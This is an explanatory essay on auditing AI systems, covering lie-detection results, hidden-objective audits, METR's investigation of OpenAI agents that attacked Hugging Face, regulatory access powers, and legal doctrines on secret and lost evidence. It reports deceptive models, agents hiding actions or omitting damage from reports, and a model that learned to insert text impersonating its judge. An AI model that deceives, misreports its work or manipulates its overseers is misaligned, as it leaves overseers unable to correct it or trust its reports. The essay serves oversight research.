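In the lie task, the language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not those instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 for only 100 transcripts and 0.98 for 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. So an auditor who can't see any internals can recover most of the loss by collecting more transcripts, but on average not all of it.

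The amount of access needed also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma would probably give auditors too little access to Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the detectors on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as denying knowledge of a topic to a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. In one new setting, models chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, and the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). More access made detection worse in that setting, and more training data often made it worse across the new kinds of lies. This is probably because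 the detectors had partly learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie, rather than when it is lying.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.67 is larger in practice than it sounds. The figures in the table hold if the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest replies as lies.

| AUROC | Share of lies caught |
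|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.92 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.67 | 15% |

If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.67 flags 15 of the lies and 495 honest replies. The database agent may leave out a warning without being told to lie, so its auditor should not rely on a detector trained on models that were told to lie. She should test the detector on practice moves with planted faults, where she knows which reports are false.

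### Auditing games

A second way to study access is to give different teams the same model but different tools, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team limited to black-box access through an API (a programming interface) did not. This is closer to a real audit than the lie task because the teams had no labelled examples of what they were looking for. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The teams may also have differed in skill.

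Later work, including AuditBench and the tests of Anthropic's tool for describing activations, uses AI investigators instead of human teams, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. The best tool in AuditBench did not need access to the model's internals. On the narrower task of detecting deception, Goyal and colleagues cite work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones. An auditor who can't see the weights therefore still has useful methods. If she is looking for an unknown goal, access to the training data may help her more than further access to the internals, but nobody has yet cleanly separated the effects of the two.

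### METR's six days at OpenAI

Researchers control who sees what in these experiments. When investigators sought to examine OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a large say in their access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

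The investigators could examine seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good its own investigation was. The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

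In some respects the investigators had much better access than Yalçınkaya. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' private reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then took 100 random messages the agents had exchanged, looked for the transcripts that had produced them, and concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The Turkish courts never arranged a similar test of the ByLock data.

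In other respects the terms fell short of what courts require. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to accept its word that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI did explain why nobody could query the main model, whereas Yalçınkaya was given no reason for the limits on his access. But no outsider could decide whether OpenAI's reason was good enough, or overrule it on what to include or remove. The Court in *Yalçınkaya* listed having a judge make such decisions among the important safeguards. The investigators had one partial substitute, a statement at the front of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

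OpenAI commented on METR's draft, but METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication. Under the reasoning in *Bönisch*, each should have had the same chance to comment on the other's report.

Depending on a company for resources and future invitations raises further doubts about an auditor's independence. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Its three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had taken part in the incident. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A court-appointed expert has less reason to worry about this,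 because the court can order the next examination whether or not the parties liked the last one.

Article 6 did not apply to any of this. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, extended a planned two-day visit to six days and gave them more data when they asked. A future investigation should mainly change the rule that gives the company the final say, since more days on site would not have given the investigators answers to questions beyond the seven agreed.

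### What regulators can now demand

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator a legal right to some of the access that METR had to negotiate. Under Article 92, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate general-purpose AI models for two reasons. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only after requesting information and finding it insufficient. It may also investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, and for this it does not have to request information first.

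The European Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to the summary on the Commission's *Article 92* page. Draft procedural rules also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

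The AI Office has begun by asking for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's investigation of a single incident took three specialists, and AI still did most of the reading, so the power to appoint outside experts may matter as much as the power to demand access.

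A regulator also has to know about an incident before it can ask for access to investigate. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters its 'substantive enforcement' stage"), reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. 高 also notes that the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

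California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, centred on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack did not trigger the duty to report. Even when the duty applies, a report gives the state the developer's account of an incident, but not access to the model. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require audits of frontier AI companies.

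Article 92 gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, not to customers, so the company that bought the database agent and an auditor working for it still need a contract or a court order to get access.

### Asking a court for access

Court orders for access are hard to get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and other automated systems and finds two recurring kinds of objection. The side that controls the system argues that its opponent hasn't shown a need for access, and that trade secrecy, privacy or cost would rule out access even if there were a need. Together these objections can block people who can't show what is wrong with the system without first looking inside it. Many cases therefore ended before trial. When courts did order disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the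 parties often settled.

The clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence could judge the program from published descriptions of its method and studies of its accuracy. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered access in 2021. The program's developer was vouching for his own work, like the food institute's director in Vienna, and the court pointed out that he had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had some involvement in the seventh.

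The *Pickett* defence also had an advantage that few others have, because an earlier court order had opened up the code of a similar program, FST. Experts found that FST ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which its documentation did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence could therefore show what a description of the method might leave out. An auditor can likewise cite a fault found inside a comparable system. The 24 proceedings all concerned one product, so they do not show how often courts refuse access to AI systems in general.

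In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to use a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing, partly because the defendant could see his own score and the answers that went into it. That amounts to a single query, which, by the reasoning of the fairness experiment, can't show whether the program scores one group more harshly than another.

Cen and colleagues also warn that a developer has stronger protection against orders to give access when it is not a party to the lawsuit. This is often the developer's position when an organisation has bought its AI system from someone else. A company that buys a database agent should therefore write a right of audit into the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

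### Secrecy, privacy and security

Developers have real reasons to resist giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used only an API to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data, train a competing model on its outputs or get round its safeguards. Access to the weights is riskier, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls, and nobody can recall the copy. Logs contain messages from users who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Preparing data for an audit also takes the developer time.

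These concerns more often justify limiting how an auditor gets access than refusing it. She can protect customers' privacy by using practice moves with invented records. She can work on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave, as METR's team did with transcripts. Courts can order the people who see confidential material to keep it secret. But embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, have more access than outside auditors and less independence, as Goyal and colleagues note.

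Both papers also propose that a developer that won't reveal internals should instead give auditors more queries or computing power. (Cen co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent support.) In the experiments, this substitution worked well for measuring fairness and reasonably well for familiar lies. It failed for manipulated answers when the auditor saw only predictions that the developer passed on, because extra queries did not help her. For courts, Cen and colleagues propose a test that considers relevance, proportionality and whether a reasonable alternative exists.

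### An access request

Article 92 requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline in each of its requests, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. A private auditor can follow the same form. In this example, the operations manager's company hires an auditor to find out how often the database agent leaves damage out of its reports.

| Part of the request | What the auditor asks for |
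|---|---|
| Basis and purpose | The audit clause in the contract; to measure how often the agent fails to report damage |
| Version | The model, settings and tools used in last month's moves, with a sealed copy held by a third party until the audit closes |
| Tests | 400 practice moves with planted faults and 400 without, run through an ordinary customer account |
| Internals | Activations from the hidden layer nearest the output for all 800 practice moves |
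| Records | Complete logs and draft reports from 100 real moves, which the auditor picks at random from the hosting provider's list |
| Help | Computing time for the analysis, and interviews with two engineers who built the agent |
| Timing | Access within 14 days, lasting 60 days |
| Refusals | For each refused item, the reason, the name of the person who decided and the closest substitute |
| Publication | Each side sees and may answer the other's report; the developer may mark confidential passages, and the auditor shows where she removed something |
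| Disputes | A technical expert accepted by both sides decides within seven days |

With 400 damaged practice moves, the auditor can measure the share of damage that the agent doesn't report, to within about five percentage points. With the 400 undamaged ones, she can measure how often it reports damage that didn't happen. She uses a customer account, which makes it harder for the developer to treat her tests differently from real work. She also uses the hosting provider's list of real moves, so the developer doesn't choose which ones she sees.

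If the developer objects to the whole list, the auditor can give up access to the internals first. She planted the faults, so she can score most of the agent's reports without seeing how it produced them. She should insist on the sealed copy and on choosing her own moves, because without them she would again rely on evidence that the developer had selected or could have changed.

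## Using evidence that the judge or the opponent may not see

The auditor's access request lets the developer mark passages of a report as confidential, but some evidence has to stay hidden from the auditor or the overseer as well. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes several leaks that show why. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information entered by healthcare workers. Evidence can also contain trade secrets, or instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

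Suppose the company's database holds the addresses of 500 customers under police protection, and the operations manager may not see those addresses. The agent reports that it changed 60 of them to correct mistakes. A program could confirm that exactly 60 addresses differ between the two servers without showing her any of them. But somebody has to compare the old and new versions with a reliable source to find out whether the changes were justified.

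### Who decides what stays secret

In 1990 a jury convicted Raphael Rowe, Michael Davis and a third man of a murder and several robberies committed in one night in Surrey. The prosecution relied heavily on three other men, who admitted stealing a car that the attackers used. One of them, Norman Duncan, was a long-standing police informer. He had told the police that Rowe and Davis were guilty, and received a £10,300 reward and immunity from prosecution for his own part. The defence learned this only in 1999, from a commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice.

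In *Case of Rowe and Davis v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the prosecution had withheld evidence at trial without telling the judge. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found the trial unfair, because prosecutors can't be left to weigh the defence's need for information against the public interest in hiding it. English appeal judges had later read the evidence without the defence present and kept it secret, but the European Court did not think this repaired the trial. The appeal judges had not seen the witnesses testify and depended on the prosecution's account of the issues. They may also have unconsciously underrated the evidence because of the guilty verdict. A trial judge could have reconsidered the evidence whenever a new issue came up.

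On the same day, the European Court decided two cases in which the trial judge had read the secret material. In *Jasper v. the United Kingdom*, the defendant had collected a load of meat with cannabis hidden in it. The prosecution told the defence that it would ask the judge to withhold material, but did not say what kind. The defence told the judge it would argue that Jasper knew nothing about the cannabis and had followed instructions he received by telephone. The judge read the material and withheld it without giving the defence reasons. The European Court accepted this by nine votes to eight, partly because the prosecution had not used the material against Jasper and the judge could change his mind at any point in the trial.

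Six of the dissenting judges replied that the defence did not know what it had to argue against, so it was "purely a matter of chance" whether it said anything relevant. In *Case of Fitt v. the United Kingdom*, the defence did know the category of the material, but the majority was just as narrow and the same six judges (Palm, Fischbach and colleagues, 2000) dissented again.

The outcome changed when the secret material could affect a decision the judge had to make. *Case of Edwards and Lewis v. the United Kingdom* (2004) involved a different Edwards from the man convicted in Sheffield. Police had arrested him in a van with an undercover officer and 4.83 kilograms of heroin, and had arrested Lewis with forged currency. Both men said that the police had lured them into crime, and asked the trial judge to stop the case or exclude the officers' evidence. Each judge refused after reading secret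 prosecution material. In Edwards's case, the material suggested that he had supplied heroin before the undercover operation began, and his lawyers could not respond because they did not know about this allegation. The European Court found both trials unfair.

An overseer can therefore review secret material to decide whether to withhold it, but she can't forget what she has read, and it may influence her if she also gives the verdict. A second person can decide what to withhold instead. If the judge is an AI model, one copy can decide what to withhold, and a fresh copy that hasn't read the secret material can give the verdict. The reviewing copy should pass on only the evidence that both sides can answer.

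### Seven questions in order

In *Regina v. H (Appellant)* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out how a judge should reach a decision about secrecy. Police said they had watched two men, H and C, handle heroin hidden in a load of timber. The men suspected the police of misconduct and asked for the surveillance records. The trial judge decided that the defence needed a special counsel, an independent lawyer who could see the secret material, although he had so far given the two files only "a very perfunctory perusal". The House of Lords held that he had decided too early. A judge should ask:

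1. What exactly does the prosecution want to withhold? The judge must consider it in detail.
2. Could it weaken the prosecution's case or strengthen the defence's? If not, the judge should not order disclosure.
3. Would full disclosure create a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest? If not, the prosecution must disclose everything.
4. Can something less than full disclosure protect both the public interest and the defence?
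5. Does that solution restrict disclosure as little as possible?
6. Would it make the trial as a whole unfair? If so, the judge must order more disclosure, even if the prosecution drops the case to avoid it.
7. Is the answer to the sixth question still right as the trial develops?

For the fourth step, the House of Lords suggested summaries, extracts and anonymised documents, each approved by the judge. The prosecution can also formally admit what the defence hoped to prove. An overseer should consider such an admission early, because it may make the secret evidence unnecessary. If the agent's developer accepts that the 60 changes were unjustified and restores the old addresses, nobody has to read the secret evidence.

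The second question would need changing for AI oversight, because English law lets the prosecution withhold neutral material and material that hurts the defence, whereas an overseer needs evidence on both sides. The House of Lords' guidance on borderline items is still useful. If the prosecution has tactical reasons for not wanting the defendant to have an item, it probably ought to disclose it. Similarly, if a developer calls a failed test a trade secret, the overseer can ask what a competitor could do with it. If the developer's only real worry is embarrassment, the test probably belongs in the evidence.

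### Special advocates and gists

Britain began using special advocates in 1997, in immigration cases involving national security. These lawyers have security clearance, see the secret evidence and argue for the person who may not see it. In 1996, the European Court had pointed to a similar procedure as a way to protect intelligence sources while treating people fairly.

*Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign nationals whom Britain detained without trial on suspicion of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. A tribunal reviewed the detentions using secret evidence, with special advocates acting for the detainees. The European Court thought the advocates could be valuable, but only if each detainee knew enough about the allegations to instruct his advocate effectively. The detainee therefore needs at least a gist, a short statement of the secret case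 against him.

The Court's examples show how specific a gist must be. If the government says that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can give his advocate an alibi, even if he never sees the evidence. But the government accused two detainees of raising money for terrorists and kept the evidence linking the money to terrorism secret. They saw evidence about the money itself, such as large sums passing through one man's bank account, but had nothing specific to rebut about the link. The Court found a violation for these two and for two others who had received only general allegations, but not for five detainees who had received more detail.

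Four months later, the House of Lords applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted the movements of suspects who had not stood trial. According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, all nine judges agreed that a suspect need not receive every detail or all the evidence. But a hearing is unfair if he receives only general assertions and the government's case rests solely or decisively on secret material.

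AI auditors face a similar problem when they keep a test secret so that the developer can't train its agent to pass it. If an auditor says only that the agent "failed a test of honest reporting", the developer can't contest the finding. She could instead say that on 12 March the agent did not report shortened text in 31 of 400 practice database moves. The developer might then find that the agent had no permission to read the log that day. The auditor would have revealed the kind of fault she tested for, but not the practice databases.

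Critics object that special advocates lose contact with the person they represent just when they need it most. Under the court rules quoted in vLex's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, an advocate may speak to that person only before receiving the secret material, unless the court gives permission. Suppose the secret file describes a meeting in Leeds on a Tuesday. The suspect may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him, and he could have mentioned it beforehand only if he had known which day mattered. Giving the suspect a gist of the file solves this problem only for the facts the gist contains.

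The House of Lords had other reasons to call special counsel "a course of last and never first resort". Such a lawyer doesn't answer to the client, needs time to learn a complicated case, and may be absent when a new issue makes the secret evidence relevant. In a submission to the Court of Appeal, the British human rights organisation JUSTICE (2015) quoted Lord Woolf's warning that a special advocate must not become a reason to reduce the protection available to the person affected. An overseer who has an advocate available may be tempted to withhold evidence that she would otherwise have disclosed.

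An overseer of AI systems can avoid the loss of contact by running a copy of the agent in an isolated environment, showing it the secret evidence, letting the inspector question it, and then deleting the copy. A court can't do this with a defendant because it can't erase his memory afterwards. But this gives a full hearing only to the agent. The people who built it may have explanations that the agent doesn't know, and they can still respond only to the gist of the evidence.

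### When a judge's review was enough

The European Court doesn't always require a special advocate or a gist. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), the Czech authorities withdrew a senior defence official's security clearance because of a secret intelligence report, and he lost his post. Neither he nor his lawyer could read the report, and he had no special advocate. The European Court found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The Czech courts could read all the secret documents and overturn the decision if the documents did not justify it. The European Court would still have liked the Czech courts to explain, as far as secrecy allowed, what they had checked and what the accusations were.

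In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), two Pakistani students faced expulsion as threats to national security. Romanian judges had read the secret file, but the students learned little more than which legal provisions the authorities had applied. Their lawyers had no security clearance, and nobody told the students that they could look for lawyers who did. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, by fourteen votes to three. It accepted that review by independent judges offers some protection, but found that this did not make up for giving the students no specific information about what they had allegedly done.

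Regner relied on the right to a fair trial and the students on safeguards against expulsion, so the two judgments don't yield a single rule about when a judge's review is enough. But in both, the judges could read the secret material and reject the authorities' case. An overseer who can't see the protected addresses is in a weaker position than those judges. If she appoints an inspector who can see them, the inspector needs the power to reject the agent's claim, or at least a guarantee that she won't accept it over the inspector's objection.

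### Source code under a protective order

Sometimes the opponent can see the evidence as long as they don't share it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey case about the DNA program TrueAllele, the evidence was source code that the developer treated as a trade secret. The developer had offered to let the defence inspect the code under supervision, provided they took only handwritten notes and accepted liability of $1 million if information leaked. The developer also argued that, at ten lines an hour, reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

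The appeal court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it. It told judges to consider whether the defence had a rational basis for its request, how specific the request was, how they could protect the company's property, and any special features of the case. The order covered the code as well as documents about its design, testing, reported bugs and changes. These records help an expert deal with the volume of code by showing which parts have caused trouble before, so the expert can start there.

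Unlike a special advocate, an expert who works for the defence can discuss the findings with the defence lawyers, within the limits of the protective order. Such an order therefore works better when the danger is that a secret will spread to competitors or the public, and poorly when the danger is the opponent learning it. For example, a developer that has read an auditor's secret test could train its agent on the questions, and a promise of confidentiality would be hard to enforce because nobody can easily tell what influenced the training.

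### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A better solution would let the overseer verify a claim without anyone on her side seeing the evidence. Cryptographers can already do this for many calculations with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For example, these proofs can show that a model's decisions meet a fairness standard without revealing the model or its users' data.

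Chiesa and colleagues proved that, in general, this does not work when the claim depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. In their example, an AI system has designed a drug molecule whose structure is a company's trade secret. A possible business partner wants to know whether the molecule has the properties the company claims. To test it independently, she needs a sample, but anyone with a sample can analyse it and learn the structure.

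The proof uses a simplified version of this example, with *m* tests, *N* = 2ᵐ possible molecules, and every result as random as a coin toss. The company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. With 100 tests, there are far too many molecules to try, yet the chance that none passes every test is about 37%.

A dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, invent its results, and send the partner exactly the messages that an honest company would send about a molecule that really passes. If she never submits that molecule to the laboratory, she also gets the same laboratory results in both cases, so no rule based on what she sees can tell the two companies apart. A reliable method must therefore have her submit the molecule, which she can't do without knowing its structure.

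Let *α* be the probability that the method rejects a true claim, *β* the probability that it accepts a false one, and *ε* the probability that the partner can recover a molecule that passes every test. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, for large *N*,

*α* + *β* + *ε* ≥ (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ > 0.36.

If the method makes each kind of mistake at most 1% of the time, it must let the partner recover such a molecule at least 34% of the time. This holds even if she is willing to take much longer to check the claim than the company took to produce it, and even if the method is allowed to reveal part of the structure as long as it hides the rest.

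The theorem assumes that test results are random and independent, that neither side can try every molecule, and that the partner can check a result only by asking the laboratory. In practice, similar molecules often give similar results. The theorem therefore shows that no method works for every claim of this type, but it may still be possible to check particular claims in secret. The theorem also doesn't apply to claims that need no outside source. The company could prove that exactly 60 addresses changed, without revealing the addresses, because that only requires comparing two databases. Proving that the old addresses were wrong would require an outside source.

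This limit also applies to debate, so adding an opponent does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the debater making the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the business partner, unable to reliably detect a false claim without learning enough to recover the secret. The proof assumes an honest opponent with limited computing power, which is also the realistic case. Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read, but it offers no similar advantage for secrecy.

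### Signed answers and whom to trust

The limit arises because the partner has to question the laboratory herself to know that a result is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove this need by having the laboratory add a digital signature to each answer, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The laboratory signs the question and the answer together, so the company can't attach a good result to a different molecule.

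The company keeps the signed results, because each question includes the structure and handing them over would reveal it to the partner. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a complete set of validly signed results and that they pass the test they agreed on. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies. The partner needs only the laboratory's public key. The method relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code, and assumes that nobody can find two files with the same code.

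For the 60 protected addresses, the outside source could be a postal registry. The agent would send it each old and new address, and the registry would sign a statement about which one was correct. The agent would then prove to the operations manager that it held 60 signed answers in its favour. She would also need a way to fix in advance which addresses the proof covered, because otherwise the agent could ask the registry about 60 unrelated addresses. For example, the administrator could run a program that computes a hash of the 60 pairs on the two servers, with random data added so that nobody can guess the addresses from the hash.

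The manager no longer has to trust the agent or an opponent, but she does have to trust the registry. It sees every address and must keep them private, sign only genuine answers, and protect its secret key. If its records are wrong, it will sign incorrect answers.

Laboratory tests add another difficulty because repeating one can give a different result. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad molecule 5% of the time. A company that submits the molecule 14 times has about a 51% chance of at least one signed pass (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and could leave the failures out of its proof. In the published method, the signer always returns the same answer to a repeated question. A real laboratory would have to do the same, or sign a single report covering every repetition.

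### Four options for an overseer

Each practical option requires the overseer to trust a different person or system.

| Option | What the overseer receives | How it can fail | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared human inspector | A reasoned opinion, without the secret details | The inspector lacks time or expertise, or can't ask the excluded party about what the evidence shows | Plant faults in practice cases; give the excluded party a specific gist |
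| Isolated AI inspector | "Justified" or "not justified" | The inspector makes a mistake that nobody can see, or obeys instructions hidden in the evidence | Measure its errors on known cases, including some with hidden instructions |
| Redacted summary | An edited account of the evidence | Whoever edits it removes the decisive part, or leaves only general assertions | Have someone independent compare it with the original |
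| Signed records | A proof that genuine answers support the claim | The source is wrong or dishonest, or answered the wrong question | Test the source with questions whose answers she knows |

An AI inspector that reports only a verdict can still leak secrets if people can ask it unlimited questions. Twenty-nine yes-or-no answers can spell out any six-letter street name, since 2²⁹ is larger than 26⁶. The company should therefore fix the questions before the inspector sees the evidence, and delete the inspector's working notes afterwards. The evidence may also contain hidden instructions. In the training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model learned to insert text that impersonated its judge. An overseer who can't read the evidence would not notice such text, so a separate program should search for it first.

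Redaction is the easiest option to arrange and the easiest for whoever holds the evidence to abuse. OpenAI, for instance, could remove most non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. An overseer can check whether a summary is specific enough by asking how the excluded party could respond if the summary were false. An agent told only that "some changes were inappropriate" can't give a useful reply, but one told that "in 12 cases the agent replaced the flat number with a different one" can explain where it found the new numbers.

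For a single check of 60 addresses, the simplest choice is an inspector who is already allowed to see them, such as a police officer responsible for the protected customers. The officer can compare each change with police records in about an hour and tell the manager how many were wrong. Because the agent has already processed the addresses, the officer can also question it about each one, as a special advocate could not question a suspect. If the agent had to change protected addresses every week, the company would have more reason to pay for signed answers from the registry.

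## Deciding when evidence is withheld, lost or destroyed

An inspector or a signed answer helps only if the evidence still exists. Suppose the database agent finishes another overnight move and reports success, but its log is missing. The agent may be withholding the log or have deleted it, or a disk fault may have destroyed it. The operations manager can't tell which, and the company wants to switch off the old server on Friday.

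### Six responses

Courts can respond to missing evidence in several ways, which the table lists from mildest to strongest. In an adverse inference, the judge draws a conclusion against a party because it failed to produce evidence it should have had.

| Response | What the manager would do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Postpone the decision until Monday | Somebody is looking for the log and delay is cheap |
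| An order to produce | Tell the developer to deliver its copy by noon | The evidence exists and the developer can release it |
| Reduced weight | Treat "all records moved" as unsupported | Other evidence can settle the question |
| Adverse inference | Conclude that the log probably showed damage | Honest agents rarely lose logs |
| Exclusion | Ignore the agent's own test result, which the log might have contradicted | The agent would otherwise benefit from the gap |
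| Halting the case | Stop the approval and keep the old server running | She can't decide fairly without the log |

American federal courts can use all of these. Under the procedural rule reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, a party that wants documents must first ask its opponent for them, and can then ask the court to order the opponent to hand them over. An evasive or incomplete answer counts as a refusal. If the opponent disobeys the order, the court may treat the disputed facts as proved against the opponent or bar the opponent from arguing the point.

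### Halting a trial in The Hague

Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting child soldiers, was the first defendant to reach trial at the International Criminal Court. The judges halted the case in June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to start, for reasons given in the Court's *Stay the Proceedings* (2008). Prosecutors held 207 items that might have helped the defence, 156 of them from the United Nations, and had promised not to show these to anyone without the provider's consent. The Court's rules allow such promises only for material that leads investigators to other evidence, but the prosecutors had made them routinely. The defence could see none of the items, and the judges had seen only 32, with parts blacked out.

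The prosecutors suggested that documents they had already disclosed contained similar information. The judges could not check this, and they doubted that a similar document could ever be an adequate substitute. It was enough that Lubanga could not have a fair trial, so they did not have to find bad faith.

In October the appeals judges confirmed the stay but described it as conditional, so the trial judges could lift it if the obstacle disappeared, according to the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008). By then the providers had agreed to let the judges see everything. The prosecutors disclosed the withheld material, and the trial judges reviewed it and lifted the stay in November. The trial opened in January 2009, and the judges convicted Lubanga in 2012.

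The judges halted the case again in July 2010, after the prosecutor missed two court-ordered deadlines to tell the defence the name of a man who had helped find witnesses. The prosecutor said that he had his own duty to protect the man. This time the appeals judges reversed the stay. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010) states that the prosecutor had to obey, but that before halting a case judges should, where possible, impose sanctions and give them reasonable time to work. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Trial of Thomas Lubanga Dyilo at the ICC* (2012), the man meanwhile agreed to let the defence know his name, and the Court never imposed sanctions.

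The two stays differed in who could solve the problem. In one, the prosecutor could have named the man at any time, so a fine might have worked. In the 2008 stay, a fine could not have released the documents, because the United Nations had to agree to their release. An overseer should find out who can supply the missing evidence before she chooses a response. If the hosting provider has the only copy of the log, punishing the agent will not recover it.

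The manager should also state what would end a halt, for example "the provider's record of last night's commands, complete and unedited". Halting is easier for her than for a criminal court, because her company would mostly lose another week's rent on a server. The judges in The Hague were very reluctant when they stopped the case, because doing so would deny victims a hearing.

### When the evidence no longer exists

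An order to produce evidence can't recover what no longer exists. Arizona tried Larry Youngblood for abducting and molesting a ten-year-old boy, who had picked him out from photographs. The police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and experts testified that tests on properly stored samples might have cleared Youngblood completely. The jury convicted him even though the judge had told them that if the state had lost evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest.

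In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. The majority reasoned that nobody could know what the lost samples would have shown, and it did not want to make the police keep everything that might matter. Justice Stevens agreed with the result for a different reason. The trial judge had told the jurors they could infer that the lost evidence would have hurt the state's case. Stevens thought their refusal to do so suggested that the other evidence was overwhelming and the lost evidence would not have mattered. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that the Constitution requires a fair trial, "not merely a 'good faith' try at a fair trial".

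In 2000, newer DNA tests on the degraded samples cleared Youngblood, and they later pointed to another man. The jurors' confidence was a poor guide to the value of the missing evidence because they had become confident without seeing it. An overseer can make the same mistake if she decides a lost log is unimportant because everything else looks fine.

Rule 37(e) has set the test for lost electronic data in American federal civil cases since December 2015. It applies only if a party should have kept the data but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may do what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The court may presume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive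 its opponent of the data.

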